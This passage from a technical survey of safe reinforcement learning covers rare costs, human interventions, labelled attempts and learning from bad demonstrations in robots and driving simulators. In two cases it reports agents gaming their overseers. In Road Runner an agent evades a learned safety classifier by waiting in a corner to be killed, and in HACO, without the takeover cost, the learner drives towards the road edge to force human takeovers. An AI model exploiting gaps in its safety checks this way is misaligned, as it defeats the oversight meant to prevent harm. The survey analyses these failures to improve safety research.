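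None of these studies adds known-bad human demonstrations to a training set and tests whether a constraint removes their effect. Sojib and Begum added novices' failures but used a filter as the remedy. Girgis and colleagues constrained a clone of human drivers but didn't label any of the recordings as bad. The unsafe demonstrators in Kwon and colleagues' study were trained agents. A direct test would train policies on the same flawed human recordings with and without a constraint. It would also need a comparison with a policy trained after deleting the marked recordings, since deletion takes fewer resources and requires no practice episodes.

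### When a constraint can work

The constraint works only if the harm can be detected during training. If a camera misses red lights at night, running them adds nothing to the recorded cost, so a learner that gains return by running lights will do so at night. The recorded cost can then satisfy the constraint while the actual number of violations stays the same.

At least one policy must also be able to do the task within the budget. If the hook is so close to the frame that every route dents it, the multiplier keeps rising and the return has less and less influence on training. The learner may then stop attempting the task, since an arm that doesn't move causes no dents.

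Finally, the learner has to find a policy that satisfies the constraint, and demonstrations can help. In the red-light example, 70 drivers stopped, so as the constraint makes running the light less likely, stopping becomes more likely. If all 100 had driven through, the constraint would still discourage running the light, but the data would contain no alternative. Swerving onto the pavement would satisfy the constraint unless that had a cost too. The learner would have to discover braking by trial and error, which is feasible in a simulator but dangerous on a road.

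Even a constraint that works perfectly allows some harm. With a 5% budget, a driver who meets 1,000 red lights may run 50 of them. If running them increases return, the best policy will use the whole allowance, as the grid-world agent's violations rose towards their 1% limits. The budget is also an average over all situations, so if one junction accounts for 5% of the red lights, the driver can run that light every time and still comply.

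Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe two alternatives to limiting the expected total cost. One is to limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. The two limits are equivalent if an event costs 1 and can happen at most once per episode, but they can differ considerably if it can repeat. Over 100 episodes, ten collisions in a single episode and one collision in each of ten episodes both average 0.1 per episode, but the probability that an episode has any collision is 1% in the first case and 10% in the second.

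The other alternative limits the cost at every step. A limit of zero forbids the event altogether. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) presents a method designed to satisfy such constraints with high probability. The method's updates rely on approximations and can still break the constraints, so it checks each proposed update during training and shrinks it if necessary.

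## Sparse costs from event detectors, trajectory labels and human interventions

A designer can easily state a limit on a rare event, such as that the arm may dent the frame in at most 1% of attempts. Training a policy to meet that limit is harder, because the learner has to estimate the dent rate from its own attempts, most of which contain no dent.

### Estimating a rare cost

Suppose a policy dents the frame in 1% of attempts and each round of training uses 100 attempts. The chance that a round contains no dents is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one dent is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The estimated rate is therefore 0% in more than a third of rounds and at least 2% in about a quarter, although the policy hasn't changed. With a 1% budget, the Lagrange multiplier falls after rounds with no dents and rises after rounds with two or more. Methods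 that compare attempts in small groups do worse, since 92% of groups of eight contain no dents.

A round without dents is also weak evidence of safety. A policy that causes a dent in 2% of attempts still has a 13% chance of completing 100 attempts without one. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 consecutive attempts without a dent. Measuring a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 9,900 attempts, or more than three days of continuous work for a real arm at 30 seconds per attempt.

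Examples of the event become scarcer as the policy improves. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured this in the video game Pong, where they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. At first, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so a person who needed 0.8 seconds per observation could collect 120 examples in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the area, the ratio was about one in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

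A neural network can also forget what it learned about an event that no longer happens, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After mastering Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes, despite a penalty for each attempt. The probability it assigned to such an action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action.

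### Finding the action to blame

A sensor can detect when the wrench hits the frame, but the decisive mistake may have come earlier. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand can prevent it. In Pong, for example, the player can keep the paddle from reaching the bottom of the screen by moving it away just in time. Losing a point often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

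When an attempt incurs a cost, such as a dent, the simplest reinforcement-learning update makes every action in that attempt less probable. A 15-second attempt at 20 steps per second contains 300 actions, of which perhaps one caused the dent. Over many attempts, the penalties on harmless actions cancel out, because those actions are just as common in attempts without a dent.

This cancellation is unreliable when there are few dents. Suppose the policy slows down halfway to the hook in half of its attempts, and the slowdown has no effect on dents. Among 10,000 attempts there are about 100 dents, roughly 50 with the slowdown and 50 without. Among 100 attempts there may be only one dent, and all the blame then falls on either slowing down or not slowing down, depending on which the policy did in that attempt. Training a model to predict future cost can spread the blame more sensibly, but the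 model has to learn from the same few dents.

### Event detectors

In a simulator, a program can flag every collision exactly. A real robot needs a force sensor or a camera, and false alarms matter more when the event is rare. Suppose a sensor detects every dent but also fires in 5% of harmless attempts, when the wrench drops onto the hook with a jolt. If the policy dents the frame in 1% of attempts, the alarm rate is

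$$0.01 + 0.99\times 0.05 = 5.95\%$$

and 83% of the alarms are false. Preventing every dent would still leave an alarm rate of 5%, so the policy could not meet a 1% budget that way. It would have to hang the wrench more gently, or stop hanging it. A less sensitive sensor would cause fewer false alarms but might miss the lighter dents.

Detection is easier when the detector only needs to recognise success. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) use such a detector in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations* (SAVED). They call its signal a sparse cost, but the cost is 1 on every step until the robot completes the task, so it measures task completion rather than harm. The designer specifies the safety constraints separately.

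SAVED learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. It accepts only plans that end near states from which an earlier attempt succeeded. Suboptimal demonstrations supply the first such states, and each new success adds more. It also learns how many steps remain from each state, so it can find a quicker route than the demonstrator took. SAVED rejects plans that the model predicts are too likely to break a safety constraint.

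In a knot-tying task on a surgical robot, SAVED succeeded in over 75% of attempts during the first 50 rounds of training, while the rival methods succeeded in under 5%. Staying near past successes helps with slow demonstrations, but it doesn't remove harmful acts from successful demonstrations. If every demonstrator dented the frame before hanging the wrench, the states around the dent would count as safe to return to unless a separate constraint excluded them.

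### Labels on whole attempts

When no sensor can detect the harm, a person can judge a recording of the attempt. Labelling every step would take too long, so the person gives one label to the whole attempt or to a long segment, and an algorithm infers which steps caused the harm.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) divides each attempt into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. Over long segments this product approaches zero (about 0.00003 for 100 steps that are each 90% likely to be safe), which makes training unstable.

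Their method, RLSF, avoids the product by copying the segment's label to every step in it. A classifier then learns the share of each state's appearances that were in safe segments,

$$\text{share}=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the state and action occur in segments with each label. The step gets a cost of 1 if this share is below one half and 0 otherwise. The multiplier method then trains the policy against these costs.

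Copying a segment's label to every step in it can assign a cost to a harmless action. Suppose drivers brake hard in 40 segments that end in a crash and in 10 that don't. The share of hard-braking segments without a crash is 0.2, so braking gets a cost of 1, although it may have made the crashes less severe. Shorter segments reduce this error, but only labels on single steps remove it.

If the evaluator is accurate and the feedback covers every state, the estimated total cost can be too high but not too low. A truly unsafe step never occurs in a segment labelled safe, so it always gets a cost of 1. A policy that meets the budget on the estimated cost therefore also meets it on the true cost. This guarantee fails if the evaluator overlooks most cases of the same fault.

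To save the evaluator's time, RLSF groups similar states and shows the evaluator only attempts that contain enough states from new groups. It requests fewer evaluations as the policy settles. Chirra and colleagues report performance close to that of training with the true cost. They also reused a learned cost to train a different robot without more feedback.

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, keep the product and make it stable by working with logarithms. Their network reads an attempt step by step and gives each step a factor $\hat p_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the attempt is still acceptable, and training fits this product to the labels. Each step's cost is then

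$$\tilde c_t = -\log \hat p_t$$

In the braking example, a factor near zero at the moment of impact is enough to account for all 40 crashes. A low factor on braking would make the other 10 segments harder to account for, so training favours a braking factor near 1.

The designer chooses the share $d$ of attempts that should be acceptable, and the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big]\le -\log d$$

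For a target of 90%, the budget is about 0.105. The logarithm makes the constraint stricter than the target. If the network gives good attempts a probability of 1 and bad ones 0.01, each bad attempt has a cost of 4.6, so the budget allows only 2.3% of attempts to be bad, not 10%. The constraint becomes stricter still if the network gives bad attempts a lower probability.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks. A program produced the labels from a true cost hidden from the learner, and an attempt was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. The program issued a label every 20 steps, or every five in the shorter tasks, so a 1,000-step attempt received 50 labels. The table gives the return followed by the average total cost. The first column shows the multiplier method with the true cost. RLSF was given the limit of 25 but not the true cost.

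| Task | True cost known | RLSF | TraCeS | TraCeS, 1,000 labelled attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circling | 46.6, 21.5 | 41.9, 1.6 | 43.2, 16.2 | 41.4, 23.6 |
| Car robot, circling | 18.3, 23.5 | 14.3, 33.8 | 17.4, 11.3 | 15.8, 13.3 |
| Four-legged robot | 3,313, 14.4 | 2,221, 5.8 | 2,885, 19.5 | 2,522, 16.3 |
| Hopping robot | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,578, 20.4 | 1,611, 17.1 | 1,426, 18.0 |
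| Two-legged robot | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,798, 0.3 | 2,211, 24.1 | 1,657, 22.6 |

TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, even with only 1,000 labelled attempts. A simpler method, designed to learn the cost and the limit together, kept it within the limit on five. RLSF often stayed far below the limit, as expected of a method that tends to overestimate cost.

These results don't show that the method can handle rare harm. An attempt could incur a cost on 25 steps and still pass, and the researchers pretrained the network on labelled attempts from an existing dataset. The results also report average cost, so they don't show whether 90% of attempts were acceptable. The learned cost tended to peak when the running total crossed the limit, so reinforcement learning still has to link the violation to an earlier mistake.

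The researchers flipped some of the labels at random to imitate careless labellers. The hopping robot's average cost rose from 18 to 34 with 5% of labels wrong, and to 49 with 20% wrong, although the paper calls the method robust up to 10% noise. On the other three tasks in this test, the cost stayed below 28, but two of the robots lost much of their return. Real labellers' mistakes are probably less random. For example, a labeller might always miss the same kind of fault.

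In one small test, a human labeller watched a simulated running robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After training with 100 labelled attempts, the robot stayed upright in 67% of test attempts with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the simpler method. Each figure is based on 30 attempts, and staying upright was the policy's only task.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

When people label recordings, any harm has already happened. Saunders and colleagues instead had a person watch the agent and block catastrophic actions before they took effect. The person substituted a safe action, and the agent was penalised for its original choice. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

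The agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well without a single catastrophe, which in Space Invaders meant shooting their own defences. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Agents that were penalised but not blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games.

In Road Runner, the agent also exploited a gap in the learned classifier. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level and score more points there. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, which the classifier did not recognise as dangerous. An agent could exploit gaps in a learned cost in the same way.

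Some of the classifier's failures came from human mistakes. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Blocking works best when the danger is easy to see just before it happens and the task is slow enough for a person to react. The experiments used slowed-down games for this reason. A robot arm running at 20 steps per second would take 16 more steps in the 0.8 seconds a person takes per decision. Dangers that appear late in a task also take a lot of human time to cover. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, and watching them would take a person at least a year.

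### Charging a cost for each takeover

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) use human takeovers as both demonstrations and costs. In their method, HACO, a person sits at a steering wheel while the learner drives a simulated car. When a dangerous situation is about to develop, the person presses a paddle, takes control and drives the car to safety.

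The learner receives no reward for progress and no signal for collisions. Its only cost comes on the first step of each takeover and depends on how far its intended action $a_n$ differed from the person's action $a_h$:

$$C = 1-\frac{a_n^{\mathsf T}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The cost is one minus the cosine of the angle between the learner's action and the person's. If the learner chose to accelerate straight ahead and the person braked, the actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If both turned the same way, the cost is close to zero. The formula ignores the size of the actions, so if the learner brakes gently when the person brakes hard, the cost is zero.

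The cost enters the policy update through a predictor $Q^{\text{int}}$ of the total discounted takeover cost to come. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\big]$$

The middle term encourages variety in the actions. $Q$ stands in for the missing reward. During a takeover, training raises $Q$ for the person's actions and lowers it for the actions the learner would have taken. The usual learning rule then passes these values back to earlier steps. The method has no budget or multiplier, so it reduces takeovers with a fixed weight instead of holding them to a chosen rate.

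The main experiments used 50 driving scenes for training and 50 new ones for testing. SAC is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and IWR is an imitation-learning method that gives extra weight to human takeovers.

| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Test success | Violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| SAC, collisions subtracted from reward | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
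| SAC with a multiplier | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 73% | 0.72 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| Cloning | 36,000 recorded steps | none | 1% | 1.00 |
| Human driver | none | none | 98% | 0.16 |

HACO took about 50 minutes to train, and the human driver was in control for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. HACO caused about 90 times fewer violations during training than ordinary SAC, mostly because training was shorter. The rate per step was only about three times lower. The finished policy was no safer than the SAC policies and had about five times as many violations as the human driver.

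In CARLA, a more detailed simulator, HACO reached a 35% success rate after 8,000 steps. Another reinforcement-learning algorithm took 500,000 steps to reach the same rate and had 81 test violations, compared with 12 for HACO.

Without the takeover cost, the learner exploited the supervisor by driving straight towards the edge of the road. This forced a takeover, which led to the human actions that $Q$ valued. With no person to take over, it never completed a test. This result and HACO's other results with altered versions of the method each come from a single run.

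The learner also copied how people intervened. People usually slow a car down to get it out of trouble, which was the right response to danger in these recordings. But HACO's policies drove slowly even when there was no danger, and often gave way at junctions. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Late, needless and missing interventions

People often take over too late. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road and starts to correct itself half a second later, just as the supervisor takes over, a fixed cost of 1 for the takeover penalises the correction. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed cost, the learner never moved from its starting position in any test. They attribute this to badly timed interventions.

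Basing the cost on the angle between the car's action and the supervisor's reduces the problem. If both steer back towards the road, the cost is close to zero. But the earlier drift, which was the actual error, also gets no cost because it happened before the takeover.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks, five times each, and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, which is 3.3 seconds, or 67 steps for an arm running at 20 steps per second. Their timing may be different at the controls of a live robot.

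During training, GAINS gives a penalty of 1 on the step just before each human takeover and a reward of 10 for finishing the task. If people intervene at different times in similar situations, the same action may or may not lead to a penalty. An average return would hide this variation, so GAINS learns a range of possible returns for each action. During training, it samples several actions and carries out the one whose worst outcomes have the highest average return.

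For example, suppose one action returns 10 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 7. The first has the higher average, 7.25, but GAINS would choose the second if it compared the worst quarter of outcomes.

GAINS reportedly achieved a 22% higher success rate than *RLIF* (2023), an earlier method that also learns from the decision to intervene. It recovered from failures up to 43% more often than the methods it was tested against. The comparison with RLIF is between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of handling inconsistent timing. GAINS also doesn't move a late penalty to the step that warranted it. Its cautious choice of actions helps the robot avoid places where people sometimes intervene, including places where they intervene needlessly.

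The effect of needless interventions depends on their pattern. If a person stepped in at random with the same probability on every step, the learner's actions would not affect the chance of an intervention, and it could lower its cost only by ending the attempt sooner. A nervous supervisor who takes over at every busy junction is more harmful, because the learner can lower its cost by avoiding junctions.

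In simulation, *RLIF* tests random interventions and interventions by an expert that tends to step in when its own action is sufficiently better than the learner's. Neither represents a person who is nervous in some situations and inattentive in others. *RLIF* acknowledges that the second model may not match human behaviour, and also includes a real-world test in which an expert supervises a robot inserting a peg.

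Clear instructions to operators may help. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions strongly affected training, and introduced a written procedure for when to step in and when to let the robot explore. The paper acknowledges that operators can't follow the procedure strictly.

A missed intervention is harder to correct because it leaves no cost. If a supervisor gets tired and stops reacting to near misses, the number of takeovers falls, just as it would if the policy had improved. Counting collisions separately can distinguish the two cases, but when collisions happen in 1% of attempts, it takes hundreds of attempts to notice the difference.

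## Learning what to avoid from bad demonstrations

Event detectors, labellers and supervisors judge the learner's own attempts, so the learner has to do harm, or come close to it, before it receives a cost. With recordings marked as bad, the learner can find out what to avoid before it acts. Such recordings often exist already, such as those of car accidents or of people learning a task by trial and error. A training method can use them to learn a cost function, give similar recordings less weight, or push the policy directly away from the behaviour they contain.

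### Matching successes and departing from failures

Marking a demonstration as failed doesn't show which part of it was wrong. A robot that bumped into someone while crossing a room may still have reached its target, and that part is worth copying. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) handles this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and trains a policy to maximise it.

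The designer first lists features of the robot's behaviour, such as being at the target or touching a person. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the method has to find the weights. Let $\mu_k^D$ be the average total of feature $k$ in the successful demonstrations, $\mu_k^F$ its average in the failed ones and $\mu_k(\pi)$ its average under the policy. The method solves

$$\max_{\pi,\theta,z}\ H(\pi)+\sum_k\theta_k z_k-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\theta_k^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_k(\pi)=\mu_k^D,\qquad \mu_k(\pi)-\mu_k^F=z_k$$

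$H$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its choices are more random, so maximising it keeps those choices random except where the data require otherwise. The first constraint makes the policy match the successes' average on every feature, and the second defines $z_k$ as the difference between the policy's average on feature $k$ and that of the failures. For a given $z_k$, the best value of $\theta_k$ is $z_k/\lambda$. Substituting this turns the two extra terms into a bonus of $\sum_k z_k^2/2\lambda$, which grows as the policy's averages move away from those of the failures. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the failures more influence.

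The final weight on each feature has two parts:

$$w_k = w_k^D+\frac{\mu_k(\pi)-\mu_k^F}{\lambda}$$

Training adjusts $w_k^D$ until the policy matches the successful demonstrations. Suppose the successful and failed demonstrations both reach the target 90% of the time, but the successful ones never touch anyone, while the failed ones touch someone in 80% of attempts. If both sets start from similar positions, a policy that matches the successes has a gap of 0 for reaching the target and −0.8 for touching someone. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the failures add nothing to the weight on reaching the target and −1.6 to the weight on touching people. A method that penalised every feature of the failed demonstrations would also penalise reaching the target, and the robot might learn to stay away from it.

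Because the bonus depends on the squared gap, it rewards departure in either direction. A policy that touched someone in 95% of attempts would be pushed to do so even more. The successful demonstrations have to prevent this. Shiarlis and colleagues start training with a large $\lambda$, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and gradually lower it. They do this to stop the weights oscillating, but it also lets the policy come to resemble the successes first.

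One test of the method used a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. Failed demonstrations improved the policy even when the robot both hit the obstacle and reached the target. Successful demonstrations rarely went near the obstacle, so standard inverse reinforcement learning gave that area a neutral reward. The failed demonstrations showed that the reward there should be low.

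The test with a real robot's data is less conclusive. It used 47 recordings of an expert steering a telepresence robot towards a person, and 59 failures that the researchers staged in a simulator for safety. They learned one reward function from each set and scored policies against both, treating them as the true rewards. Learning from the failures as well as the expert recordings raised the policy's score on the expert's reward function but made little difference on the one learned from failures, apparently because imitating good behaviour was already enough to avoid the failures.

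### Suspect examples and conflicting signals

Nobody may have marked the bad demonstrations. Choi, Lee and Oh, in *Robust Learning from Demonstration Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes and Sparse-Constrained Optimization*, infer which they are. Their 2016 method uses Gaussian-process regression, which predicts the action in a new state from the recorded actions and gives more weight to recordings from similar states. Each example $i$ gets a *leverage* $\gamma_i$ between −1 and 1, and the method multiplies the similarity of two examples by

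$$\cos\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}(\gamma_i-\gamma_j)\Big)$$

A new state has a leverage of 1, so the multiplier is 1 for an example with leverage 1, 0 for leverage 0 and −1 for leverage −1. A leverage of −1 pulls the prediction towards the opposite of the recorded action, which isn't always an improvement. Steering right makes sense if a driver steered left into a wall, but if a driver braked too gently, the opposite is to accelerate, which is worse.

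When the method has to infer the leverages, it restricts them to between 0 and 1, so it can ignore a suspect example but can't push the policy away from it. It chooses the values that maximise

$$\log p(\text{recorded actions}\mid\gamma)-\lambda\sum_i|\gamma_i-1|$$

Each example has its own leverage, so without the second term the method could discount good examples just to get a smoother fit. The second term keeps most leverages at exactly 1, which encodes the assumption that errors are few. A squared penalty worked less well because it tended to leave the bad examples with too much influence.

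In a simulated navigation task with 50 short recordings, the method outperformed the methods it was compared with once about 5% of the recordings were bad. However, the bad recordings were optimal paths for a different reward, which are more orderly than human mistakes. Like Sojib and Begum's filter, the method needs most of the examples to be good.

Labels remove the need to guess, but good and bad recordings usually have many steps in common. In GAIL, a classifier rewards the learner for resembling the expert. If the same classifier also has to push the learner away from bad demonstrations, the shared steps produce conflicting updates. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *MixGAIL*, therefore train the classifier only on the expert and put the bad demonstrations into a separate reward with a fixed formula:

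$$r(s,a)=-\log D(s,a)+\eta\,\frac{u_E}{u_E+u_N},\qquad u=\Big(1+\frac{d}{\alpha}\Big)^{-\frac{\alpha+1}{2}}$$

$D$ is the classifier's probability that the step came from the learner. The distances $d_E$ and $d_N$, which give $u_E$ and $u_N$, measure how far the state is from the expert's states and from the bad ones. A state equally far from both scores a neutral 0.5, and a state nearer the expert's scores higher. Training usually lowers $\eta$ over time because the classifier becomes more reliable. Because the distances are root mean squares, the score reduces each set of states to its average, a weakness it shares with the score Kwon and colleagues used.

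In a racing simulator, GAIL took 3.7 million steps to reach 95% of the expert's performance and MixGAIL took 2.7 million. The version with conflicting updates took 2.8 million and its final performance was slightly lower, so the conflict did less harm than the argument suggests. Learning took almost the same time whether bad examples made up 20% or 50% of the data.

On a small remote-controlled car, MixGAIL averaged 97% of the human expert's distance round the course over four runs, and GAIL averaged 80%. The bad examples in both experiments came from partly trained policies. Both methods also require trial and error, during which a real car can crash.

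### When avoiding bad demonstrations helps

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, a 2024 paper on safe reinforcement learning by Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, is named after the principle behind these methods. Imitating good behaviour and avoiding bad behaviour have different effects, as a calculation for a single decision shows.

Suppose a policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and an attempt that includes $a$ turns out well with probability $g(a)$. The overall success rate is $\bar g=\sum_a\pi(a)g(a)$. If someone deletes the bad attempts and clones the rest, the new policy takes $a$ with probability $\pi(a)g(a)/\bar g$, and its success rate is

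$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)\,g(a)}{\bar g}\,g(a)=\bar g+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\bar g}$$

Imitating the good attempts therefore never makes this decision worse, and it helps only if some actions turn out well more often than others. If the choice of action doesn't affect the chance of a good outcome, the variance is zero and nothing changes.

Labels on an action are much more useful than labels on its outcome. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 drivers run a red light. Suppose 99% of those who stop complete the trip without an accident, compared with 80% of those who don't, so the overall success rate is 93.3%. Deleting the trips that end in accidents and cloning the rest raises it only to 94.1%, and the clone still runs 26% of red lights, because most drivers who ran the light had no accident. If the labeller had marked every driver who ran the light, whether or not an accident followed, a clone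 trained only on the unmarked drivers would always stop.

Deletion also discards what the accidents reveal, which is that about 90% of them involved running the light. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use this information by minimising the difference between two divergences:

$$D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d^G)-\alpha\,D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d^B)$$

Here $d$ describes how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, and $d^G$ and $d^B$ describe the same for the good and bad demonstrations. The first term pulls the policy towards the good data and the second pushes it away from the bad. For a single decision, and $\alpha$ below 1, the solution is

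$$d(a)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{d^G(a)}{d^B(a)^{\alpha}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, this is the square of the good frequency divided by the bad frequency. An action that is equally common in both sets keeps the same relative weight as before, so this method doesn't penalise shared behaviour either. In the red-light example, a policy trained this way, with outcomes as the only labels, would run 1.4% of red lights, compared with 26% after deletion, and would succeed 98.7% of the time.

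The term that pushes the policy away from bad demonstrations, weighted by $\alpha$, must not outweigh the term that pulls it towards good ones. Expanding the objective gives $(1-\alpha)\sum d\log d$ plus terms that are linear in $d$, so it is convex when $\alpha$ is at most 1, and any local minimum is also a global one. With $\alpha$ above 1, the objective is no longer convex, and training could settle on a poor solution.

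A policy trained only to differ from bad demonstrations has nothing to direct it towards good behaviour. It differs most when it puts all its probability on whatever the demonstrators did least. If no bad driver swerved onto the pavement, for example, swerving onto the pavement is an ideal choice under this objective. Bad demonstrations are therefore useful only alongside another source of information about what to do, such as good demonstrations or a reward.

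Hoang and colleagues can't apply the formula for a single decision to a whole task, because each action affects which states come next. Their method, ContraDICE, trains one classifier to distinguish the good steps from the rest of the data and another to do the same for the bad steps. It combines their outputs into a score for each step and learns a value function $Q$ that takes later steps into account. It then clones the good and unlabelled data, weighting each step by $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly high values count. The method trains offline, without new practice attempts.

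The tests covered nine simulated tasks in walking, hand manipulation and kitchen work, each with two datasets. In the walking tasks, the learner got one good recording, ten bad ones and a large unlabelled set that mixed 30 expert recordings with poor ones. The other datasets followed the same design. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to the benchmark's reference expert. ContraDICE averaged 94.1, compared with 78.8 for the same method without the bad recordings and 26.4 for cloning the unlabelled set. The bad recordings raised the average score on each of the 18 datasets. SafeDICE, an earlier method that uses bad and unlabelled recordings but no good ones, averaged 19.5.

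The gain was largest where the learner had the most room to improve. In a task where a robot hand moves a ball, the bad recordings raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1. Across the four hand-manipulation datasets whose bad recordings came from humans, the average score rose only from 103 to 107. ContraDICE reportedly also performed well with a single bad recording.

These results are more about incompetent demonstrations than harmful ones. The "bad" recordings in the walking tasks came from random or half-trained policies, and the paper's main results report return but not cost. The bad recordings also came from the same source as most of the unlabelled set, so they probably helped mainly by showing which unlabelled recordings to ignore. Recordings of someone who does the task well but dangerously would be a harder test.

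### Learning a cost from skilled but unsafe recordings

Two methods by the same team address that case. In both, every demonstration has a high return, but a small set marked as bad also has a high cost. The learner has no access to the rewards or costs.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, in *SafeMIL*, start with 50 bad recordings and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. Comparing single recordings would be unreliable because an unlabelled one may be just as bad as a labelled one. SafeMIL therefore compares *bags* of $K$ recordings. If a share $\rho$ of the unlabelled recordings is safe, a bag of them contains at least one safe recording with probability

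$$1-(1-\rho)^K$$

With $\rho=5\%$ and the paper's bag size of 128, this is 99.9%. A network assigns a cost between 0 and 1 to each step, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its recordings. Training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{score(bad bag)}}}{e^{\text{score(bad bag)}}+e^{\text{score(unlabelled bag)}}}$$

which makes the bad bag score higher. The policy then clones the unlabelled recordings, each with a weight of $\exp(-\hat C/\beta)$, where $\hat C$ is its estimated total cost. This softly filters the data and doesn't hold the policy to a budget.

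The paper proves that, if bad recordings all have similar costs, the bad bag has the higher cost with probability $1-(1-\rho)^K$. This formula may not hold when their costs vary widely. For example, if 5% of the unlabelled recordings are safe with a cost of 10, and bad recordings average 100 with a standard deviation of 50, the bad bag has the higher cost in only about 76% of comparisons. A model can still be trained on such comparisons because the errors partly average out, but it needs more of them.

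The longer version of the paper, *SafeMIL* (2025), gives results for six simulated tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for learning safe behaviour from fixed datasets. In the table, a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs has a return of 1 and a cost of 0. T-REX here learns a reward that scores unlabelled recordings higher than bad ones, and uses it to weight the cloning.

| Task | Cloning: return, cost | T-REX: return, cost | SafeMIL: return, cost |
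|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, speed limit | 0.97, 14.7 | 0.96, 9.3 | 0.99, 1.2 |
| Swimming robot, speed limit | 0.87, 89.8 | 0.80, 60.4 | 0.87, 10.2 |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 1.00, 38.5 | 0.99, 25.7 | 0.95, 0.9 |
| Point robot, circling | 1.08, 83.4 | 0.88, 4.8 | 0.94, 39.2 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 1.70, 10.3 | 1.59, 11.0 | 1.46, 5.6 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 1.02, −10.7 | 0.90, −15.1 | 0.95, −10.3 |

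SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four tasks, with little loss of return on the three with speed limits. On the circling task, T-REX was much safer than SafeMIL. On the button task, SafeMIL was no safer than plain cloning. Even cloning had a lower cost than the reference policy on that task, so a cost of zero in this table doesn't mean that a policy is safe. All the tests used 50 bad recordings, so they don't show how well SafeMIL would work with fewer.

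Their other method, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), puts a learned cost into a constrained problem. It uses the same labels but drops the assumption that unlabelled recordings are either clearly safe or clearly unsafe; they now cover the whole range of costs. The cost network again learns to score bad recordings above unlabelled ones, this time by comparing them in pairs. A second training term gives steps from the same short segment similar internal representations.

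In place of the missing reward, OSIL relies on the high return of the unlabelled recordings. If $\pi_U$ is the policy that produced them, then

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_U)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi_U\,\|\,\pi)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that a single action can change the expected return, and the divergence is the largest in any state. A policy that stays close to the data can't lose much return, so OSIL replaces "maximise return" with cloning:

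$$\min_\pi\ -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]\le b$$

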